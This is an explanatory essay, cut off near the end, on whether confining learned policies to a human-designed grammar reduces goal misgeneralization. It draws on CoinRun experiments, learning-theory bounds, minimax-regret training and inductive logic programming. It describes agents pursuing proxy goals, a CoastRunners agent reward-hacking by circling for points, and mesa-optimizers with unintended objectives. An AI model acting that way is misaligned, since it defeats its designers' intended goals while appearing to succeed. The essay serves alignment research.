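# Does restricting learned policies to a human-chosen grammar reduce goal misgeneralization?

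## Goal misgeneralization and policies written in a grammar

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine learning system, trained with correct feedback, keeps its skills when circumstances change but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. It arises because training often cannot distinguish between goals that produce the same good behaviour in every training situation and differ only later. One proposed remedy is for people to design a small language and restrict the system to learning rules of behaviour that the language can express. The system then cannot learn an unintended goal that the language cannot express. Evidence on whether this works comes from several fields, including some not concerned with goal misgeneralization.

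### Two failures after a shift, and one before it

Much of the direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, and training changes the policy to increase total reward. Usually the policy is a neural network, a large formula containing numbers that training adjusts. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those the agent meets later.

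*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) supplied the standard definition. Let R be the reward the designers intended and trained on, and R′ some other reward. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if, after a distribution shift, it earns little of R because it still acts capably but appears to optimize R′. R′ is a proxy if it matches R in training but differs from it later. An earlier version of the paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco et al., 2021), explained that an agent has a goal in this sense if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does, so the network need not represent the goal internally.

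In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent stops acting competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent. The agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes, and in training it often has a partner, a scripted bot that visits them in the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swapped in a partner that always takes a wrong order, the agent crossed the obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the partner and repeatedly incurred penalties. It did far worse than a random policy, although its observations included the rewards it had just received.

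Langosco and colleagues also turned the distinction into a calculation. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what an agent did, and compute its probability under two hypotheses:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The left-hand sum runs over possible goals R, on the assumption that the agent was pursuing one of them. The right-hand sum runs over "devices" d, which are arbitrary fixed rules for reacting to inputs. In both, η is each candidate's prior weight. Low reward together with p_agt > p_dev counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, trajectories that headed reliably for the goal's former location were rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999, the same as trajectories that reached the real goal. Trajectories that wandered at random away from a memorised path were rated at 0.07. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so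 most experimenters watch where the agent goes instead.

Distinguishing capability failures from goal misgeneralization matters in practice because a change that reduces the first can worsen the second. Suppose a policy plans using a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the model of reward is biased, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

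A wrongly specified reward is a separate problem from goal misgeneralization, and it exists before any shift. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2016 case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which researchers used the in-game score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. A misgeneralizing agent, by contrast, has a correct reward but does badly on it in the new situation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that one system can have both problems.

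### The CoinRun experiment

The reference case for goal misgeneralization is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They first released it in 2021, calling the problem "objective robustness failure", and published it at a machine-learning conference in 2022 using the current name. They describe their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The game they used, CoinRun, comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a study of whether agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles. The level ends if the character touches an obstacle or after 1,000 time steps.

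Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network that saw only the pixels of the screen, on 100,000 computer-generated game levels for 200 million steps. The agent earned a reward of 10 for getting a coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level. It generally ignored the coin, though it occasionally ran into it and picked it up. The behaviour was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds.

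That test could not distinguish "go right" from "go to the end wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times that it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward while the agent trains, had learned a different proxy from the same training process. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

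A policy that cannot see the coin will still sometimes hit it, so the 2022 paper included a baseline with an invisible coin. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that baseline, but later replications suggest that seeing the coin has little effect on its behavior. Shah and colleagues found nearly identical rewards with the coin visible and invisible. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested policies on 50,000 shifted levels. A standard agent got 59.13 percent of the coins, and a policy that picks at random among three rightward moves got 55.50 percent. They attributed the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and traps. Their scoring differs from the 2022 paper's, so the figures are not directly comparable. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) examined the internal state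 of a CoinRun agent and concluded that it does not seem to represent the coin.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in this game by training further agents with the coin placed at random in only 2 percent of the training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000. Randomising more levels reduced it further. The 2021 version of their paper reports shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11 percent, and the 2022 version goes up to 20. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by scattering the coin over only the last fifth of each level, after which the agent found coins anywhere.

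Varied training does not fully solve the problem. In a companion experiment in the 2022 paper, the agent was a mouse in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Varied training also depends on someone thinking to move the coin or the cheese. Shah and colleagues call the difficulty of anticipating every relevant kind of variation the core problem with this remedy, and it is the main reason to look for a remedy that acts on the policy rather than the training data.

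### What a grammar is

When two goals fit the training equally well, the one an agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on one policy over another. This bias is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find yellow lines in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, but their agents tended to favour shape. Restricting policies to a human-chosen grammar makes part of this inductive bias explicit.

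The grammar is usually context-free. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) defines such a grammar for policies by its placeholders (nonterminals), finished words (terminals), rules for replacing placeholders, and starting placeholder. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to its placeholder regardless of what surrounds it.

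Take an open rectangular room of square cells, with an agent and a coin. The agent moves one cell at a time, and the episode ends at the coin. Here is a grammar for it, with start symbol P and a bar for "or":

```
P → A  |  if C then P else P
C → coin_left | coin_right | coin_above | coin_below | wall_right
A → left | right | up | down
```

The condition `coin_left` is true when the coin's column lies to the left of the agent's, and `wall_right` is true in the last column. To derive a policy, begin with P and replace one placeholder at a time until none remains:

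```
P
if C then P else P
if wall_right then P else P
if wall_right then A else P
if wall_right then up else P
if wall_right then up else A
if wall_right then up else right
```

The agent runs the finished program afresh at every step. This one takes it right as far as it can go and then up, into the top right corner. If the coin always lies in that corner during training, the program is perfect, and once the coin moves it is the mouse and the cheese over again. The intended policy is also in the grammar, eight replacements longer:

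```
if coin_left then left else
if coin_right then right else
if coin_above then up else down
```

A designer can tighten such a grammar in three ways, and they have quite different effects on the corner policy.

*Vocabulary* determines what a policy can refer to. Without `wall_right`, no program can take the agent to the corner for every coin position, because the agent cannot detect when it has reached the right wall. This rules out the proxy, but training won't necessarily produce the intended policy, because `if coin_right then right else up` also performs perfectly in training. After the shift, that policy leaves the agent pushing against the top wall whenever the coin is to the left of or below its starting cell, which is closer to a capability failure than to goal misgeneralization.

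*Form* determines which constructions are available, such as loops, memory, or nested conditions. The toy grammar allows nested conditions but not loops or memory. That is enough for an open room, but in a maze with dead ends, a policy without memory can't record which passages it has already tried.

A *length* limit caps the size of a program. The grammar yields 4 programs with no `if`, 80 with one, 3,200 with two and 160,000 with three, counting programs separately if they are written differently but behave alike. A cap of two `if`s greatly reduces the number of programs, but it removes the intended policy and keeps the corner policy. An agent that must reach a coin anywhere needs all four actions, and a program with two `if`s contains only three.

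Preferring short programs without a hard cap has the same drawback. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post by two participants in an AI safety summer school, conjectures, without testing it, that agents by default learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training. In a grammar, though, simplicity can be measured by program length, which the designer can change. Adding an action `toward_coin` to the rule for A shortens the intended policy to one word, making it shorter than the corner policy. To do this, the designer must already know that the coin is the intended goal and have some way to locate it in the agent's observations.

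A working grammar can be very small. In *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026), a program is either an action or `if B then A else E`, where B is a condition, A is an action and E is another program, up to a maximum depth. One of these programs, with a single `if`, balances a pole on a cart with the maximum score of 500. Its condition is a weighted sum of all four measurements of the cart and pole, with learned weights. A grammar of this kind restricts the form and length of a program but lets any measured quantity, including a proxy, enter the sum. Grammars for simulated car racing and for Karel, a robot on a grid, add sensor arithmetic or loops, and similar rules can limit what a language model writes.

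### The hypothesis and the experiment it needs

The hypothesis is that, given the same training, a learner restricted to a human-chosen grammar will pursue a proxy goal less often than an unrestricted learner. Work on programs as policies usually makes a less specific claim. For example, *InnateCoder* (2025) states that such policies can generalize better to unseen scenarios, depending on the language. That claim covers skills as well as goals, and an improvement in skill alone would not support the hypothesis.

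Restricting a learner to a small set of policies does not guarantee that it will learn the intended one. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by choosing three weights, for cost, number of stops and night travel. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three and dislikes stops most. The two choices she makes in training both favour a non-stop flight, and weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain them just as well. An assistant that learns those weights would book an expensive night flight, the worst option on offer. People had picked all three features and the intended policy was available, but the training data did not distinguish it from the wrong one.

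Readable policies have also failed. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree, a policy made of nested if-then-else questions, that solved the one grid it was trained on but got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Inspecting the tree revealed the fault before any test, and training on randomised grids fixed it. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck better fits the description of a capability failure. Neither example refutes the hypothesis, since neither includes an unrestricted learner for comparison.

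An ideal experiment would keep the task, the reward and the observations the same, change only the grammar, and then apply a shift that separates the intended goal from the proxy. Published comparisons have often not done this. Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined several in which programs had generalized better than neural networks, and found that networks could do as well once they received equally sparse observations or a more cautious reward. The training levels also have to match, since *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents are less prone to pursue a proxy when levels are chosen by how far the agent falls short of the best possible result than when they are sampled at random.

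The search for a policy is harder to hold constant. In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later version of their paper, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues argue that generalization outside the training distribution requires that the set of policies contain one that generalizes and that the search be able to find it. Programs and networks generally need different search methods, so comparing them changes both the set of policies and the search. A cleaner test would compare two grammars that differ by a single word, such as `wall_right`, using the same search procedure for both.

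Goal misgeneralization could be measured with Brown and Young's method. They put each trained agent in mazes with two objects, testing 276 pairings for 100 episodes each, and recorded which object it reached first or whether it ran out of time after 200 steps without reaching either. If one object is the coin and the other is the proxy, the object reached first distinguishes the two goals, and a high rate of time-outs suggests lost capability. The experiment should also include a policy that cannot see the coin, as in CoinRun, to show how many coins an agent collects by accident.

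The choice of definition could still make the count misleading. Shah and colleagues apply the term "goal misgeneralization" only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would enable it to do the task. A program whose grammar has no word for the coin fails that condition, so it would count as a capability failure however skilfully it heads for the corner. A designer could then bring the rate of goal misgeneralization to zero by deleting the word. Langosco and colleagues' definition does not include this condition. The experiment should therefore count every agent that competently reaches the proxy, and record separately whether its grammar could express the intended policy.

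## What learning theory says about a smaller set of policies

The standard argument for a small grammar rests on a theorem that a learner needs fewer examples when it chooses from a smaller set of policies. Schapire and Xi (2008) prove it in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes on the theory of machine learning. The theorem applies only when new situations come from the same source as the training ones, and goal misgeneralization appears when they do not.

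### The finite-hypothesis bound

Let H be the hypothesis space, the set of all policies that a learner can return, and let |H| be the number of policies in it. The learner plays m training levels, each an independent draw from a probability distribution D, and returns a policy that succeeds in every one of them. A policy's error is the probability that it fails in a fresh level from D. The designers choose an error ε that they can accept, and a probability δ that an unlucky sample misleads the learner. If

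m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm, then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned policy has an error of at most ε. Schapire and Xi state this for rules that classify examples. It carries over to policies because the proof uses only whether a rule gets an example right, and a policy either succeeds in a level or fails.

The proof starts with a single bad policy, meaning one whose error exceeds ε. It passes one random level with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent levels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad policies, so the probability that at least one of them passes all m levels is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this last quantity to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

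With ε = δ = 0.05, a space of 2^20 policies (about a million) requires 338 levels, and a space of 2^10 (1,024) requires 199. The toy grammar for the rectangular room yields 163,284 programs with up to three `if`s, which requires 300 levels. Capping programs at two `if`s leaves 3,284 of them and lowers the requirement to 222. The cap also removes the intended policy, which the formula does not account for.

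Schapire and Xi also describe a flawed argument that leaves out |H|. It treats the returned policy as though someone had fixed it before seeing any levels, and with the same values it would give a requirement of only 60 levels, however large the grammar. In fact, the learner picks its policy after seeing the levels, and picks one that passed, so the more candidates there are, the likelier it is that some bad one passed by luck. A smaller grammar reduces that danger. But when the coin sits at the right-hand end of every training level, a policy that ignores the coin passes for a reason that holds throughout training, not by luck.

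The guarantee helps with goals only under two conditions. One is that H contains the intended policy. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020), a survey of systems that learn rules written in logic, states that searching the smaller of two spaces leads to fewer errors if both contain the target. If H lacks the intended policy, the learner usually finds nothing that fits the training data, and somebody notices. But if H contains a proxy that fits, the learner returns the proxy and training looks like a success.

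The other condition is that later levels come from D. Suppose the learner has a million candidate policies and 100,000 training levels, the number in the CoinRun experiment. With δ at 0.05, the formula guarantees an error below 0.0002. If the coin never moves in training, levels with a moved coin have probability zero under D, so a policy that simply runs right has zero error under D and satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't apply to levels where the coin has moved, because they don't come from D.

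More training levels help only if some of them contain a moved coin. If a share α of levels contain one, the chance that m training levels include none is (1 − α)^m. If α is 2 percent, for example, 149 levels give a 95 percent chance of at least one moved coin.

A finer measure of size does not fix this. Many grammars contain infinitely many programs, because a condition such as `distance < t` allows any number for t. For such cases, Schapire and Xi suggest counting the distinct behaviours that H produces on m examples. For instance, a rule that answers yes to everything on one side of a threshold can label m points in only m + 1 ways, even though there are infinitely many thresholds. But if the coin never moves during training, "go to the coin" and "go to the right wall" produce the same behaviour on every training level, so they count as one policy even though they behave differently after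 the shift.

### Three grammars for one coin

A small example shows the exact effect of each restriction. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The coin is at the right end in every training level and at the left end after the shift. Grammar A contains two programs, `to_coin` and `to_right_wall`, which both collect every coin in training. Grammar B contains only `to_coin`, and grammar C contains only `to_right_wall`.

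If the learner picks uniformly among the programs that succeed in training, it learns the wrong goal with probability 1/2 under A, 0 under B and 1 under C. Restricting A to B therefore removes the problem, while restricting A to C doubles the risk, even though A and C each contain exactly one spurious policy, meaning one that fits all the training evidence but is wrong elsewhere. The finite-hypothesis bound doesn't distinguish between the two restrictions. With ε = δ = 0.05, it is 74 levels under A and 60 under either B or C.

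The same arithmetic applies to larger grammars. Suppose g policies pursue the intended goal, s policies pursue a proxy, and all of them perform perfectly in training. A uniform random choice among them picks a proxy policy with probability s/(s + g). Removing policies lowers this probability only if it removes a larger fraction of the proxy policies than of the intended ones. A designer who removes policies without regard to their goals, for instance by limiting program length, cannot be sure of that.

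Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that does allow for a shift. They consider rules that answer 0 or 1, which fits the corridor if 0 stands for left and 1 for right. Leaving out a correction for limited samples, their result is that every rule h in H satisfies

error after the shift ≤ error in training + ½d + λ.

The shift can change the probability that two rules in H disagree. The divergence d is twice the largest such change, in either direction, over all pairs of rules in H. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error in training and error after the shift that any single rule in H achieves.

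Under grammar A, the two programs never disagree in training and always disagree after the shift, so ½d is 1. λ is 0 because `to_coin` is right in both settings. Grammars B and C contain one program each, so ½d is 0 for both. But C's only program fails every shifted level, so its λ is 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | both | `to_coin` | `to_right_wall` |
| Training levels required by the finite bound | 74 | 60 | 60 |
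| Chance of the wrong goal, uniform choice | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| ½d | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| λ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Limit on error after the shift | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing policies from a grammar can't raise ½d, because there are fewer pairs of policies that could disagree, and it can't lower λ, because there are fewer policies to choose from. A restriction therefore tightens the limit only if it lowers ½d by more than it raises λ. Going from A to B does this, since ½d falls to 0 and λ stays at 0. Going from A to C moves all of the risk from ½d to λ, so the total doesn't change.

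Designers can measure only one of these two terms before deployment. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate d from unlabelled examples, which here are new levels without rewards. With a small grammar, designers can take every program that passed training, run it on the new levels, and check whether the programs behave differently. This check would reveal the ambiguity under A, but it would reveal nothing under C, where there is only one program and so nothing to compare it with. Estimating λ requires knowing the right answers after the shift.

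In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that no algorithm can guarantee success after a shift just because a small class contains a good rule. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from after the shift. The result holds even when the right answer for any given input stays the same and the learner knows a small class containing a rule with low error in both settings. In Grammar A, for example, suppose one designer wants the coin and another wants the agent at the right wall. Their training rewards are identical, and so are the unlabelled levels they can offer. An algorithm that returns `to_coin` for the first designer will also return it for the second, for whom it is the wrong policy.

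Levels that merely look alike are not enough either. In one of the paper's examples, training and test points alternate so closely along a line that no interval separates them well. Every training point has label 0 and every test point has label 1. A threshold can fit either set alone perfectly, but the threshold that does best in training is wrong on nearly all the test points.

### Preferring short programs

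Few learners choose uniformly, although assuming they do is convenient. Many program-search methods prefer short programs. A common way to express this preference is to give an L-bit program a prior weight of 2^−L, so each additional bit halves its weight.

Suppose `to_right_wall` takes 2 bits, because the language has a ready-made word for moving right, and `to_coin` takes 5 bits, because the program must first locate the coin. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Both programs pass training, so the ratio stays at 8 to 1, and the learner pursues the proxy with probability 8/9, compared with 1/2 under a uniform choice. A search that tries the shortest programs first and stops at the first success would always return the proxy. If the designers instead gave `to_coin` a one-bit name, the learner's probability of pursuing the proxy would fall to 1/3.

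In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a theoretical paper on trained models that pursue objectives of their own, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a general reason to expect proxies to be shorter than correct objectives. More objectives match the reward only in training than match it everywhere, so several of them will usually be simpler than any correct one. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures that care about food and pain, which are closely tied to the senses. Caring about genes directly would have required an inborn model of DNA, which early humans had no means of observing. Similarly, in a grammar, a wall that the agent can detect by bumping into it is shorter to describe than a customer's satisfaction, because the wall is closer to what the sensors measure.

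Training may give neural networks a similar bias, even though nobody specifies it. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* illustrates this geometrically with three adjustable parameters. The networks that pursue a goal form a surface if the goal fixes one parameter, but only a line if it fixes two, so training is more likely to reach the first kind of goal. A reader's comment on the post suggests looking instead at the order in which a network learns things. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that training by small improvements tends to produce a proxy first, because pursuing a proxy requires fewer parts to work together. Neither idea comes with an experiment. If the comment is right, program length would be a poor guide to what a network learns, and comparing the two kinds of learner by simplicity alone would be misleading.

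A single training level can overturn a preference for short programs. If the designers add a corridor level with the coin at the left-hand end, `to_right_wall` fails it, and a learner that requires success in every level rules that program out. Under grammar A, the learner then returns `to_coin` with probability 1, regardless of the two programs' lengths in bits. Under grammar C, no program passes, so the designers learn before deployment that their grammar is missing something.

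However, many learners tolerate some failures because rewards are often noisy. If each failed level divides a program's weight by ten, one level with the coin moved lowers the odds on the proxy from 8:1 to 8:10, a probability of 4/9. A second lowers the probability to about 7 percent. Moving a few coins is easier than removing words from the grammar, which requires the designers to know which word is the proxy. But somebody still has to think of moving the coin, which is the difficulty Shah and colleagues identified.

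### Excluding search and excluding goals

Hubinger and colleagues give a separate reason to limit what a learner can express, based on the kind of program it finds. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A chess program that looks ahead through moves is an optimizer. A bottle cap is not, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, even though the person who designed it was an optimizer. They call a trained model that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Training selects the model for its output, so the mesa-objective need not match the reward outside the training levels.

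"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that the more kinds of computation a model can carry out, the more likely training is to find an algorithm that searches. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer. Networks with memory are better candidates because they can keep intermediate results from one step to the next. Pressure for short descriptions also favours search. Listing every turn of a long maze takes many bits, while a general procedure for solving any maze is fairly short, so a learner that looks for the shortest program might find the general procedure even if it trains on only one maze.

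Varied tasks push the same way, and the paper has a simple model of why. Suppose training can apply P bits of selection in total, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. The levels come in N kinds, each needing a completely different policy. Let x be the amount of selection that the model performs for itself, by searching, when it meets a level, and let f(x) be the training effort needed to produce a model capable of that. The rest of the training effort has to cover all N kinds, so each level benefits from

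(P − f(x))/N + x.

If each bit of search takes ten bits of training effort, so that f(x) = 10x, then search is worthwhile once there are more than ten kinds of level. The numbers are illustrative, and Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that makes questionable assumptions. Still, the model suggests that varied training, which worked as a remedy in CoinRun, also makes search more worthwhile.

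A narrow grammar can keep x at zero no matter how varied the levels are. Programs in the toy grammar for the rectangular room cannot try out plans. They are much closer to a table of answers than to a chess program, and none of them contains an explicit objective. Restricting the grammar this way therefore prevents mesa-optimizers in the strict sense. This conclusion is firmer than the hypotheses about neural networks, which concern only what is likely.

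But a policy can have a goal without doing any search. The corner program, `if wall_right then up else right`, does no search, yet it heads for the corner as reliably after the coin moves as before. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the one an observer would infer from its behaviour, whether or not the system represents it anywhere. Their bottle cap has only a trivial behavioural objective, because its goal is best described as "behave like a bottle cap". The corner program's objective, "reach the corner", is useful because an observer can use it to predict where the agent will go from cells the observer has not yet tried.

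Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization likewise concerns behaviour and does not mention internal search. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it also does not formally specify how low the reward must be. In the corridor, the one-instruction policy `to_right_wall` satisfies the definition after the shift, and a grammar that bans search can still consist of that instruction.

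Excluding search does limit how well an agent pursues a wrong goal in unfamiliar surroundings. If there is an obstacle in the middle of the room, the corner program can push against it for ever, which is a capability failure, while an agent that planned a route to the corner would go round. Hubinger and colleagues expect optimizers in general to pursue their objective more consistently after a shift, because optimizers compute each action from that objective. They also concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. The limit applies equally to the intended goal, since an agent without search also cannot plan a route around the obstacle to reach the coin. A grammar without search may sacrifice too much capability in chess and Go, where the best programs that Hubinger and colleagues knew of used look-ahead.

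One compromise is to write the search by hand and have the learner supply only the goal. The language would then have a planning command, `reach(X)`, and the grammar would list what X may be. Hubinger and colleagues discuss such designs and argue that there is less need for training to produce its own search procedure, and that designers can train the objective directly. They also note that the training data still underdetermine a learned objective outside the training distribution. In the corridor, the choice between `reach(coin)` and `reach(right_wall)` has the same ambiguity as grammar A, but an agent that learns the wrong goal can now get past any obstacle to reach it.

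Restricting the language can rule out some goals that training on behaviour alone cannot. In another example from the same paper, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A model that maximizes button presses and a model that maximizes light behave identically, so scoring their output cannot separate them. The designers of a grammar can exclude the first model by allowing `press_button` as an action but leaving it out of the list of goals. Hubinger and colleagues wanted a similar way to select neural networks by their internal workings, but in 2019 they judged it out of reach. A grammar makes a crude version of that selection before training begins, provided that its terms mean what the designers think they mean.

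According to the 2019 paper, large capacity can potentially both help and harm. A model with little capacity is less likely to become an optimizer, but it may be unable to represent the intended objective and so can at best approximate it. Grammar C is the extreme case, and grammars that cannot express the intended policy also raise other problems.

### Changing the training objective instead

Another remedy changes the training objective instead of the set of policies. Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies training that minimizes the agent's worst-case regret instead. Regret in a level is the reward that the best possible policy would earn there minus the reward that the agent's policy earns. During training, a second program, called the adversary, keeps choosing levels where the agent's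 regret is high. If the agent ignores the coin, its regret is high in levels where the coin has been moved, so the adversary selects more of those levels.

The paper proves a result about each method. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than c short of the optimum under the intended goal. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A share α of levels is distinguishing in training, and a larger share β is distinguishing after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so it may stop within a tolerance t of the optimum.

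For ordinary training, the theorem says that if α is no larger than t, some policy counts as nearly optimal in training but pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than βc short of the best achievable reward. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is one example. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. After deployment, it loses more than c in a share β of levels. In the corridor with 1 percent of coins moved, `to_right_wall` averages 0.99 and `to_coin` averages 1, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best could return either. The theorem proves that this failure is possible, but its likelihood depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

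Under minimax regret, any policy within t of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within t of the best achievable reward after deployment, provided the adversary could have chosen the deployment mixture of levels. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that sees the whole level can act optimally in each one. The policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most t, and its regret in deployment cannot exceed its worst case.

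This guarantee holds only if the adversary can reach levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and if the reward is correct in those levels. Unlike a grammar, though, the method doesn't require designers to know in advance what the proxy is.

The experiments used neural networks in three grid-world mazes. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with additional runs at zero and 100 percent. In the first maze, cheese usually lies in the top left corner. In the second, it usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, keys open chests. Its ordinary levels contain 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. Its distinguishing levels contain 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting more than it can use.

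Ordinary training led to the proxy until the share of levels that distinguished it from the intended goal reached about 10 percent in the corner and keys mazes and about 1 percent in the dish maze. In CoinRun, 2 percent had been enough, and that was the smallest nonzero share Langosco and colleagues tried. The new results suggest that the necessary share varies a good deal between environments.

The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels in most cases. In the corner maze, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when 1 percent of training levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination was ACCEL, whose adversary edits levels as well as replaying them, with a graph algorithm that computed the best achievable reward exactly. It avoided the proxy in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. In the main experiments,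 edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so training that started without distinguishing levels never included any. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL was able to prevent goal misgeneralization from the same starting levels.

The weak point was estimating regret, which depends on the best achievable reward. In most real tasks nobody can compute that reward, so the researchers also tested using the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level as an estimate. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys maze. Chests are scarce in that maze's distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance, and the estimated regret stayed low in those levels.

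Choosing the levels with the lowest reward does not remove the need for an estimate. The paper shows that choosing levels this way can lead to goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little reward to any policy. A maze with the cheese walled off gives every agent a low score, and training on it does not help the agent learn to seek cheese. Regret is zero in such a maze because even the best possible policy gets no reward.

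The thresholds of 1 to 10 percent are high compared with grammar A, where a single moved coin was enough. Most of the difference comes from the rule for accepting a policy. A learner with two programs can run both on every level and reject whichever one fails, but with millions of programs it usually has to accept one with a high average score. The theorem about ordinary training then applies to programs as much as to networks. A small grammar therefore helps indirectly, by making an exact check practical.

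The two remedies can be combined, but the regret guarantee must then be adjusted, because its proof assumes that the agent can choose from all policies. Within a grammar, the smallest achievable worst-case regret, r, may be above zero, and the proof then shows only that the agent comes within r + t of the best achievable reward. r is 0 for grammars A and B but 1 for grammar C, which makes the guarantee for C vacuous.

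Whether the designers notice this problem depends on how they measure regret. If they compute the best achievable reward independently, as the graph algorithm did, regret under grammar C stays at its maximum in every level with a moved coin, which exposes the problem. If they use the highest reward the agent has earned, `to_right_wall` is compared only with itself, so its estimated regret is zero in every level. Training then appears to succeed even though the agent walks away from the coin.

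## What inductive logic programming found about restricting the language

Learning theory leaves the choice of language to the designer. Researchers in inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples, have worked on that choice since the field began in 1991. They have to restrict the language because otherwise there would be infinitely many sets of rules to search. They wanted speed and accuracy on ordinary test data, so their experiments give only indirect evidence about unintended goals. But because the rules are short and readable, we can often see which rule a restriction removed and what the system learned in its place.

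### Examples, background knowledge and rules

Cropper and Dumančić introduce the field with four people. Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, while Claire and Dave are estate agents. Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. Only Alice is happy. The learner receives one positive example, `happy(alice)`, and three negative examples, `happy(bob)`, `happy(claire)` and `happy(dave)`. It also receives background knowledge, the predefined relations from which it may build its rules. Here these are facts such as `enjoys_lego(claire)`. The task is to find rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply every positive example and no negative one. This rule does so:

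```
happy(A) if lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)
```

The capital letter stands for any person, and the comma means "and".

The negative examples rule out shorter rules. `happy(A) if lego_builder(A)` would fit every remaining example without Bob, and `happy(A) if enjoys_lego(A)` would do so without Claire. Bob and Claire each have one of the two features without the other, so they separate the features as a moved coin does in CoinRun.

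Background knowledge can also contain general definitions. For example, the relation `head(A,B)` holds when B is the first element of the list A, however long A is. A table of features, the usual input to other learning methods, could not store this relation for infinitely many lists.

### Mode declarations and metarules

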